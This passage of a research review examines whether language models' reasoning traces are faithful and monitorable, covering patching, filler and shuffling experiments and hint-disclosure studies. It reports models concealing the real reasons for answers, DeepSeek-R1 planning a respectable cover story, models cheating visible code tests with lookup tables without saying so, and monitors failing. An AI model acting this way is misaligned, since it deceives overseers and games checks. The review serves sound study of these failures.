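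The effect was similar at layer 4 (78.3%) and gone by layer 20. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that information about the name moves to later tokens in the lower and middle layers.

For Qwen3-4B, the share of load-bearing steps stayed between 75% and 79% at every task length. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it was 54.8% overall and fell from 68% on two-step tasks to 30% on six-step tasks. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's steps become decorative as problems get harder.

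The fall could also come from mistakes after the patch, because the model must complete every remaining lookup correctly to give the predicted answer. If it got each lookup right 85% of the time, it would complete five in a row only 44% of the time, even if it used every step. The score for text editing also fell steeply. It stayed 9 to 19 points above the patching score, so it can't have been much above 49% on six-step tasks. The results for this model also rest on only 120 of the 250 runs, because it failed the rest or used the wrong format.

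### Why text editing scores higher

In Qwen3-4B, 111 steps produced the predicted answer only when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the text, and 14 only when they patched the activations. Text editing produced the predicted answer more often by 11.4 percentage points overall, 20.2 on two-step tasks and 6.6 on six-step tasks. They take this to mean that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps, since a model may change its answer after an edit simply because it rereads a transcript that no longer makes sense.

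But patching could also understate the dependence. A patch at layer 8 leaves the old name in the keys and values of the layers below, so the model has evidence for both names, whereas editing the text changes the name at every layer. The researchers also had to cut off part of the activations when the two names differed in length. Text editing scored higher than patching the fact in the prompt, so the model could follow a changed name more than 83% of the time.

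If influence means how much the answer changes when the trace changes, the text edit measures it directly. The patch tests more narrowly whether the answer depends on what the model stores at those tokens from a given layer upwards. A difference between the two results doesn't by itself show that the text edit is wrong.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only small models from one family on synthetic lookups, and they acknowledge that mathematics or programming might give different results. They also note that patching an early layer comes close to replacing the word itself, which is why they chose layer 8 over layer 4 for their main result.

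### The CoT Mediation Index

*Bypassing the Rationale* gives a very different picture of the same model. Its measure, the CoT Mediation Index (CMI), compares the damage from patching the trace with the damage from patching other text. The researchers start with a prompt that includes reasoning and a known answer. At layer $\ell$, they replace the hidden states at the reasoning tokens with hidden states from a prompt without reasoning, and record how far the log probability of the answer falls. They call this fall $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$, counting any rise as zero. As a control, they patch the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning and average the fall over several draws, which gives $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. Then

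$$\text{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

The index is 0 when the two falls add up to less than 0.0001, and the denominator can't go below 0.001. The researchers call $1 - \text{CMI}_\ell$ the bypass score.

If patching the reasoning lowers the log probability by 0.6 and patching the control tokens lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the falls are 0.06 and 0.02, so it doesn't show the size of the effect. If both falls are 3.0, the index is 0, although the answer depends heavily on the reasoning. The control tokens can come from the question, in which case a model that needs both the question and the reasoning will look as if it bypasses the reasoning.

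The table gives the index for a selection of models, averaged over layers, on 20 questions from StrategyQA.

| Model | Mean CMI |
|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 |
| Phi-4 | 0.0065 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored higher than Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, and the researchers suggest this is because the smaller model was trained for reasoning. The only model they tested on GSM8K was DialoGPT-large, an older chat model, using 20 problems. Its scores ranged from 0 to 0.87, and five were exactly 0.

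Qwen3-4B therefore scores zero here, although its answers depended on three quarters of its steps in the lookup tasks. The task may be part of the reason, because a model can often answer StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions from what it knows but cannot guess the teacher of an invented name. Somov and colleagues likewise found that models depended less on intermediate steps when they could solve the task directly.

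The procedure probably matters more. The "reasoning" in the StrategyQA prompts was material from the dataset, such as facts and a list of sub-questions, and the model wrote none of it. Nearly all scores on TruthfulQA were zero, but those prompts contained no reasoning, only the instruction to think step by step, so a zero there isn't evidence that a model ignored its reasoning.

The choice of replacement activations is also a problem. The researchers copied hidden states by token position, but the prompt without reasoning was much shorter, so many reasoning tokens had no natural counterpart in it. The shorter prompt also ended with the answer, so some of the inserted hidden states may have contained the answer and made it more likely. The index would count that increase as no effect.

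Averaging over layers lowers the index further, because a patch above the handover has little effect even in a model that uses its reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that a low score at one layer may only mean that the model read the reasoning at a lower layer, so "bypass" is too strong a name for $1 - \text{CMI}_\ell$. The lookup study gives better evidence about Qwen3-4B, because the model wrote the steps itself and each patch had a predicted result.

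### Patching features

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information, so replacing all of it doesn't show which part mattered. Some researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They can then transfer or remove individual features, each of which ideally represents one concept.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein used two kinds of prompt for GSM8K problems, one that began with three worked examples and one that contained only the problem. They took the features at the last token of the first prompt, inserted some of them at the same point in the second, and measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting just two features raised this log probability by more than 3.2 in one version of the test. In Pythia-70M,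 the transfer did not reliably help and often did harm.

In the larger model, randomly chosen features, used as a control, often worked better than the features that differed most between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so feature 500 in one dictionary need not represent the same thing as feature 500 in the other. If the numbering doesn't correspond, ranking features by how much they differ between prompts means little, and the control result is less surprising.

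The experiment also provides little evidence about written reasoning, because the features came from layer 2 before the model had written anything. They reflect the effect of seeing worked examples, which may include learning what kind of answer to give.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used one shared autoencoder for both conditions, which solves the numbering problem. They ran each model once with the question alone and once with the question and the model's own reasoning. At the answer position, they identified the features active in both runs. They then removed those shared features from the run without reasoning and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

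$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

Here $r$ is the original hidden state, $r'$ is the same state without the shared features, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, $\Delta p$ is 0.6.

They compared removing the shared features with removing the same number of random features that were active in only one of the runs. In one version of this control, they also matched the size of the change to the hidden state. Removing the random features had almost no effect across five models and four sets of questions. Removing the shared features had nearly as much effect as removing the same number of the most active features, and removing further features along with the shared ones made little difference. These careful controls show that the shared features matter to the answer.

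The effect usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, for example at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B on a set of logic questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect varied by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. The overlap between the two runs' features predicted its size poorly. Questions with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than chance to have an above-average effect.

A high $\Delta p$ doesn't show that the reasoning influenced the answer, although Wang and colleagues read it as a sign of faithful reasoning. If a model ignored its trace completely, its hidden state at the answer position would be almost the same with and without reasoning, so the two runs would share nearly all their features. Removing those features would wipe out the answer, and $\Delta p$ would be high. The researchers also kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer in both runs, where reasoning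 was least likely to have made a difference.

### Whether the measurement changes the mechanism

Patching and text editing both assume that the model works the same way during the experiment as it normally does. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) argue that this can be false. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace in their standard format includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611. A model that computes from the edited number should then write 641, but GPT-OSS-20B wrote the result that follows from the edit in only 21.1% of 256 sums. It usually wrote the original result, which is 541 in this example.

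By itself, this result suggests that the model had worked out 541 some other way and hardly used the written number. Kang and colleagues propose instead that the model normally uses the number but stops when it detects a fault. They tested this explanation in two ways.

First, they patched the activations at the changed number one layer at a time. The model mostly wrote 641 when the patch was in layers 5 to 19, and mostly still wrote 541 when it was in an earlier or later layer. If the lower layers check the number for consistency, a patch above them would bypass that check.

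Second, they controlled the model's attention by recording attention weights from 20 other, unedited sums and imposing them on the runs with a changed number. The model now followed the change 73.3% of the time. To check whether any fixed set of weights would have this effect, they repeated the test with weights recorded from edited sums, and the model followed the change 14.7% of the time. The model apparently attends to the written number in an ordinary run and shifts its attention elsewhere after an edit.

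This is good evidence that a text edit can understate how much a model normally uses a step. But for the step that restates the final sum, imposing ordinary attention weights made the model follow the change less often. The control also gave less clear results for the first addition, where weights recorded from edited sums often made the model write numbers that only resembled the original or the edited result. Like editing the text, imposing attention weights risks putting the model in an unfamiliar state.

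It is unclear how the model detects the fault. Subtracting an activation direction associated with doubt and backtracking raised the share of sums that followed the change (from 21.1% to 56.6%), while subtracting random vectors had no meaningful effect. But the average difference in activations between edited and unedited runs was barely aligned with that direction. Kang and colleagues call these results inconclusive.

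The trace contains 511 twice, as the result of the first addition and at the start of the second. In one additional test, the model followed the change 9.4% of the time when the researchers changed only the first copy, and every time when they changed both. The model was evidently responding to the conflict between the two copies, which suggests that researchers can reduce the problem by changing every copy of a number.

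Text edits therefore had less effect than middle-layer patches in the addition task, the reverse of what Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In the addition task, the model could compare the edited number with another copy and could probably do the sum without the trace. In the lookup task, the prompt contained facts that led on from the new name, so the model could continue from there. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane advise treating text-editing scores as upper bounds on how far an answer depends on the written steps, but the addition results show that they can also be too low.

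## Separating the words from the extra computation

Removing or truncating a reasoning trace takes away both words and the computation the model would have done at those tokens, so either loss could explain a worse answer. Swapping in an unrelated trace of similar length changes the words but keeps the amount of computation about the same.

The usual control replaces the trace with an equal number of meaningless tokens. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with its trace, 40% without one and 45% with dots in its place. The dots recover only 5 of the 40 points, so most of the benefit must come from something the dots lack. That could be the meaning of the words, but written tokens also allow a kind of computation that dots don't.

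### What extra tokens add

In a model with 32 layers, 100 dots between the question and the answer add 3,200 layer computations, and the answer tokens can attend to the results. But the model processes the dots in parallel, and information moves up a layer each time it passes from one token to another. So the longest chain of dependent steps is still 32 layers long, however many dots there are.

Each token the model writes can extend the chain by another 32 steps, because the model chooses the token at the top layer and reads it back in at the bottom. After 100 written tokens, the chain can be 101 × 32 = 3,232 steps long. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma, in which this extra depth helps transformers with problems that are hard for shallow parallel computation.

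Each generated token carries little information from the model's top layer back to the bottom, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The extra depth therefore helps only if the chosen tokens record something useful. Replacing a trace with dots preserves the number of tokens but not the depth, and the text of the dots can't record a result.

Comparing two pasted texts avoids this difficulty. The model reads a pasted trace in parallel, just as it would read dots. If the two texts have the same number of tokens, they allow the same amount of computation before the first answer token, so any difference between the answers must come from what the texts contain.

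### Filler tokens

Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of the filler test in 2023. They replaced the reasoning with strings of dots up to the length of the longest traces, and accuracy did not rise on any of their eight question sets. Extra tokens alone evidently did not help that model. However, it had not been trained to use dots, so it might still have done useful hidden computation at the positions of ordinary words.

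In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained models to use filler. Wang reports that meaningless strings preserved much of the benefit of intermediate tokens on some tasks. One of Pfau and colleagues' tasks was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A model can check many triples at once, so the task suits the parallel computation that filler allows. The result shows that a transformer can learn to use filler, but not that ordinary models use their reasoning traces this way. Brauer and colleagues' transfers between rows of dots are further evidence that a model can store something useful at meaningless tokens.

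Newer models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones with no visible working. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the models took. If such a model still answers correctly after its trace is deleted, that is weak evidence about whether it uses the trace when it has one, because it can solve many problems with or without it.

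### Scrambled text

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested which features of a finished trace help a model answer. They had one model write a trace, rearranged it, and gave it to the same model or another one, which then answered. They used eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

The harshest version shuffled all the words. Milder versions divided the trace into short windows and shuffled the windows, keeping the word order within each. For example, two-word windows could turn the invented trace "each box holds 12 eggs so three boxes hold 36" into "hold 36 eggs so each box three boxes holds 12". Another version shuffled whole sentences.

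The table gives accuracy for one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems without answer options.

| Text given to the model | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Two-word windows shuffled | 75.9% | 49.5% |
| Three-word windows shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
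| Five-word windows shuffled | 81.3% | 65.7% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Full trace | 84.2% | 72.3% |

On MMLU-Pro, the shuffled words alone gave 57% of the benefit of the full trace, and two-word windows gave 76%. On MATH-Hard, the figures were 41% and 62%. Wang and Wei measure how much of the remaining gap a window of $n$ words closes:

$$\text{GR}(n) = \frac{\text{Acc}(n) - \text{Acc}(\text{words shuffled})}{\text{Acc}(\text{sentences shuffled}) - \text{Acc}(\text{words shuffled})}$$

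For this pairing on MMLU-Pro, two-word windows close 45% of the gap and three-word windows close 63%. In mathematics, some pairings needed five-word windows to close half the gap. Wang and Wei suggest the model may need quantities, operators and intermediate expressions to appear together.

Sentence order therefore has little effect when a model reads a finished trace, and grammatical sentences help but are not essential. Short phrases matter more, probably because they keep a number with its unit or a "not" with the word it negates. When Wang and Wei patched activations from the three-word version into the fully shuffled one, the second and third words of each window restored more of the support for the right answer than the first word did. Those words still have their original neighbour on the left, where the model can attend to it. Most of the effect arose in layers 4 to 12.

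A shuffled trace could also help just by containing the answer. To test this, Wang and Wei removed every sentence that declared an answer, which made up 3% to 11% of the words, depending on the question set. Accuracy did not change detectably on two multiple-choice sets and changed by about half a percentage point on a third. As they removed more text from the end, accuracy declined smoothly, with no sudden drop at the conclusion. Replacing words from the right option with words from a wrong one lowered accuracy further, but the model chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time.

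Garcia, by contrast, found that Qwen 2.5-7B lost more than half its accuracy when a neutral sentence replaced the answer line. The newer models may be better at working from the steps. The format could also explain the difference, because a trace that compares several options may contain evidence for the right one throughout. Wang and Wei's controls mostly remove one kind of clue at a time, so the remaining clues may make up for the missing one.

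In another test, replacing the trace with Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of about the same length gave almost no benefit. This controls for extra computation better than dots do, because the model was trained on plenty of ordinary prose. On these questions, neither extra tokens nor a relevant topic explains why traces help.

Order may still matter while the model is writing. The model wrote the original trace in sequence, so each step could use the results of earlier ones, and those results remain in the text after shuffling. The experiment measures what a model can get from a finished trace, not what it needs to produce one.

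### Illegible text

If a model can use scrambled words, it may also be able to use text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller report that Jose (2025) found leading reasoning models sometimes write passages that look like nonsense in otherwise sensible traces. Removing those passages lowered performance considerably, so they apparently helped.

But removing a passage also removes its tokens. A stricter test would replace each unreadable passage with an equally long one from another trace. If performance still fell, the particular words must have mattered.

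How often models write such passages is also uncertain. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA's science questions, with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in Jose's test, and no trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of Jose's had scored above 7. Some of the nonsense may therefore come from how a company runs the model rather than from how the model learned to reason. The rerun does not contradict the finding that removing unreadable passages did harm.

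Sullivan and Koller explain why training can allow a model's wording to change. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers puts no direct pressure on the trace, so any wording that leads to the right answer earns the same reward. Training on example solutions does restrict the wording, because the model has to match the examples. They define language drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

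Here $x$ is a prompt, and $P_{\text{human}}$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that people and the model give to each combination of trace and answer. Under their assumptions, they prove that drift has no upper limit when training rewards only answers, but is limited when a model learns from a fixed set of examples. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

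The last result doesn't prove that good reasoning has to become unreadable, because the measure covers answers as well as traces. As a model becomes certain of the right answer, it gives almost no probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes write, and this alone can make the drift grow without limit. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can occur entirely in the answers, and that their theorems don't establish how much drift practical training requires.

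Readable text can also mislead a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models, even when the models needed their written reasoning to reach the answer.

### The case for studying activations instead

Wang argues that researchers should treat a model's changing activations, not its written words, as the reasoning. Wang compares three explanations for why reasoning helps: the meaning of the text, the path the activations take, and the amount of computation. Most experiments change more than one of these. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, changes all three.

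To separate them, Wang proposes comparing six conditions:

- an unchanged run
- a change to the relevant content of the trace
- a control with equally long text but without that content
- a targeted change to the activations
- a control change to the activations that uses the same computation
- extra computation with no targeted change to either text or activations

Researchers should decide beforehand which results would favour each explanation. For instance, if extra computation alone produced most of the gain, neither the text nor particular activations would be the main cause. Researchers should also measure when the model's answer becomes fixed.

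Wang then compared methods that work through text, activations or extra computation, with each using the same amount of compute. The table shows the most accurate kind of method on each of four sets of tasks and its lead in points over the next best.

| Tasks | Most accurate | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (school mathematics) | Activations | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | Text | 2.3 |
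| MATH (competition mathematics) | Extra computation | 3.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | No clear winner | 0.6 |

On GSM8K-Platinum, preserving the chosen activations while corrupting the text worked 4.9 points better than preserving the text while removing those activations. On HotpotQA, preserving the activations worked 1.9 points worse. Wang concludes that researchers should study activations by default, except on tasks that force the model to use written steps or that mainly reward a longer search.

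This is a reasonable research strategy, but the comparison is weak evidence about how models ordinarily use their traces. Steering activations may improve accuracy in a way the model would not have used by itself. Text did better on HotpotQA partly because the experiment required the model to work from a written retrieval plan. Matching the compute also requires deciding how many written tokens one change to the activations is equivalent to, and with leads of 2 or 3 points, a different ratio might change the winner.

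The stronger objection is that a model can perform only a limited number of dependent steps in a single pass. When a calculation needs more, an ordinary model has to carry intermediate results forward in the tokens it writes. Activations determine which tokens those are, but the calculation still depends on the text. Wang accepts that written reasoning can be an essential part of the computation in such tasks. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many tasks are like this, which depends on how much a model can do before it writes anything.

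### Trends in unwritten reasoning

That amount is growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity, meaning more accurate text prediction, after a model's initial training. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues from similar evidence that all leading developers should publish both figures for their models. If the relationship holds, models will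 need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve, even if nobody trains them to hide their reasoning.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

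A looped model raises the limit on depth by running the same layers several times before it writes the next token. With 32 layers and four loops, it can carry out 128 dependent steps without writing a word. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that Astra would use this technique, called recurrent depth, and draganover refers to reports that Astra is a looped transformer. Experiments on such a model that compare texts of equal length also have to keep the number of loops the same, or the amount of computation will differ.

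Some models replace the written trace with a few internal vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether monitors could detect that an answer relied on a hint, both in these models and in models that reason in words. Detection depended more on the task and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. In these tests, which covered mathematics and question answering, the lack of a readable trace was not the main obstacle as long as the monitor could examine the activations.

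## When influential reasoning omits the real reason

A trace can influence a model's answer without including the real reason for it. The loan model's recommendations mostly followed its traces, but those traces never gave nationality as a reason. A trace can also include the real reason without affecting the answer.

| | Trace names the real cause | Trace omits the real cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trace steers the answer | After training with a method called CoT Gradient, an arithmetic model writes a hinted number in its trace and uses it there | The loan model follows its trace, which discusses only the applicant's finances |
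| Trace does not steer the answer | A model notes a professor's hint in its trace but would follow the hint without the trace (invented) | After ordinary training, the arithmetic model takes the hint from the prompt and rarely mentions it |

Both arithmetic cases come from training experiments by Jia and colleagues. Real models fall between the cells because influence and disclosure vary by degree. Qwen3-8B is closer to the invented case. On hinted science questions, it acknowledged hints more often than the comparison model, but hiding its trace changed its answers less.

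### Hints in the prompt

The usual test of disclosure adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it. According to the news article *Reasoning for No Reason*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in 2025, all pointing to wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Some were innocent, such as a professor's opinion, while others presented the answer as information the model had accessed without authorisation. When a model gave the hinted answer, another model checked its trace for a mention of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it appeared to rely on it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

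The disclosure rate counts only answers that the hint seems to have changed:

$$\text{Disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{answers changed to the hinted option}}$$

If a hint changes 40 of 200 answers and the traces for 10 of those 40 acknowledge it, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. This test doesn't alter the trace, so the rate doesn't measure how much the trace influenced the answer.

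*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, some released in late 2025 or early 2026, with the same six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the hinted option. A language model judged that 69.7% of the reasoning traces from these cases openly relied on the hint. A second method searched the traces for words such as "professor" and passed only those without a match to three other judges. The table shows a selection of models.

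| Model | Disclosure, single judge | Disclosure, keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The two methods differ because a trace can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason for the answer. For the professor's opinion, the keyword method counted 97.3% of traces as disclosure, while the single judge counted 53.9%. Most traces evidently mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the opinion as a reason.

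DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is nearly twice the 39% from 2025. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the rise is poor evidence that models have become more open. Within the study, where comparisons are fairer, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points above DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points above the older QwQ-32B. Model size made little difference. OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more capable.

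Disclosure also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed unauthorised access but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Training can reduce disclosure much further. Young reports that when Yanda Chen's team used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

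Users often see only the final answer, where acknowledgements of hints are even rarer. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked for a single option, so there was little reason for the answers to include an explanation.

### Reasons inserted into the trace

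Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted the cause of a model's answer into its reasoning trace, then tested whether the model would later disclose it. They call this method thought injection.

The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that models almost always included, such as Einstein in this example. The researchers inserted a hint into the reasoning trace to leave that item out, and the model then finished its reasoning and wrote the list. In extreme hints, the stated reason was hatred of humans. In plausible hints, it was milder, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Three models answered every request 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each kind of hint, producing 45,000 lists.

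The researchers then asked why the model hadn't mentioned the item. An explanation counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason, in any wording, and presented it as the model's own. A language model judged the explanations and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of 500 sampled explanations. In the table, the hit rate is the share of lists that included the expected item.

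| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, no hint | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Hit rate, extreme hint | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Hit rate, plausible hint | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosure, extreme hint | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosure, plausible hint | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The prompt was the same with and without a hint, so the fall in hit rates is strong evidence that words in the trace can change an answer. Averaged over the three models, 92% of explanations after extreme hints and 60% after plausible hints omitted the real reason. For Qwen3-235B alone, the figure after extreme hints was 82%. Models usually gave a different reason, for example that Einstein's most important work came too early in the century.

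These figures need qualifying because the 30,000 follow-up questions covered every run with a hint, including those in which the model had kept the item and had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its lists after plausible hints. If none of those runs counted as disclosure, excluding them raises its disclosure rate from 35.3% to about 63% (35.3/56.4). After extreme hints, the same correction raises the rate only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

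Each hint also combined an instruction with a reason, and the instruction may have produced most of the effect. Qwen3-235B left the item out about equally often whether the reason was hatred of humans or something mild. A hint that gave only the instruction would test whether the instruction alone is enough. If the reason made no difference, a model that explained "I decided to leave him out" would be describing the cause correctly, but the judge would not count it as disclosure.

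The 92% non-disclosure rate measures how often models concealed the reason when questioned afterwards. The reason for leaving out Einstein, hatred of humans, appeared in plain words in the first trace. The rate is therefore evidence against relying on a model's later account of itself. It can't be compared with the prompt-hint results, which measure how often the trace itself omits a cause.

In one trace before the later explanation, DeepSeek-R1 recalled excluding Einstein out of "personal resentment toward humanity" and planned a respectable explanation to hide this. In another, it described the omission as intentionally provocative, a description that a monitor could more easily overlook. In both examples, the system prompt had told the model that users could not see its trace without permission, which may have encouraged the concealment.

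The position of the hint also mattered. When Hao and colleagues asked for the most important American presidents and put a hint against Lincoln in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1's output cited the user's instruction to leave him out. When they put the hint in the system prompt or the trace, the output cited historical criteria instead.

They also compared Qwen3-8B's activations during its explanations with directions associated with particular traits. The strongest correlation was with sycophancy, at 0.56, while the correlation with dishonesty was 0.41. Without the same figures for honest explanations, these correlations are weak evidence about why the model omitted the reason.

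### Training that routes information through the trace

Jia and colleagues changed reinforcement learning so that models would rely more on their traces. Ordinarily, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a checker scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The four new methods change only the update.

The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the update recomputes the response's probabilities. The model therefore learns to produce the answer from the trace. But answer tokens could attend to the prompt when the model wrote the response, so the update trains a different computation from the one that produced it.

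The gradient mask avoids this mismatch. The model computes the answer with full attention, but the update can't directly strengthen the attention from answer to prompt. Let $G_{ij}$ be 1 for connections from an answer token $i$ to a prompt token $j$ and 0 for all others. The attention score $z_{ij}$ becomes

$$\tilde{z}_{ij} = \text{sg}(G_{ij} z_{ij}) + (1 - G_{ij})\, z_{ij}$$

where sg, for stop-gradient, keeps the number but treats it as a constant when the update calculates gradients.

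CoT Gradient controls which tokens contribute to the update. If a layer with weights $W$ turns input $x_t$ into output $y_t$ at each token $t$, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is normally a sum over all tokens. CoT Gradient keeps only the terms for the trace $C$:

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \in C} x_t^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_t}$$

The answer still affects these terms because answer tokens attend to the trace, so the model learns from how its processing of the trace affected the answer. But the same weights process every token, so the update also changes how the model handles the prompt and the answer.

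FACT, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, makes the prompt less dependable. It calculates which small change to the prompt's hidden states would increase the loss most, applies that change and then updates the model:

$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})$$

For a gradient of (0.3, −2.0, 0.01) and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the change is (0.05, −0.05, 0.05). The words of the trace don't change, so the model may be more likely to rely on them.

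### Results on arithmetic, code and mathematics

In the arithmetic task, Gemma3-1B solved multiplication and division problems that came with a note giving a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. During ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them. Its overall accuracy levelled off near 75%, the accuracy it would get by always copying the guess. All four methods substantially increased the share of traces containing the guessed number. CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

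A trace that contains the guessed number does not necessarily disclose the guess. When the guess is right, a trace that solves the problem properly will contain the same number. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the guess either in the trace or in the prompt and used the KL divergence to measure how far each change moved the answer:

$$R = \frac{|\text{KL}_{\text{trace}}| - |\text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}{|\text{KL}_{\text{trace}}| + |\text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}$$

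Shifts of 0.6 for the trace and 0.2 for the prompt give a score of 0.5. The score became increasingly negative during ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and both masks. FACT improved the score less consistently. A negative score means that the guess influences the answer mainly through its appearance in the prompt, but the answer may still depend on other parts of the trace.

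In the code-repair task, Gemma3-4B received a faulty program with visible tests and was rewarded for passing them. It could cheat by writing a lookup table that returned the expected output for each test. With every training method, it ended up passing almost all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its traces almost never revealed the cheating. In one trace, the model proposed comparing parts of a grid and adding error handling, but then wrote a lookup table.

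The gradient mask also left the cheating hidden. With CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, the model still cheated, but it wrote the lookup table in its trace much more often, where a monitor could see it. CoT Gradient had this effect most consistently, and a language model that judged its traces found that almost all the cheating solutions disclosed the cheating. The larger Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern.

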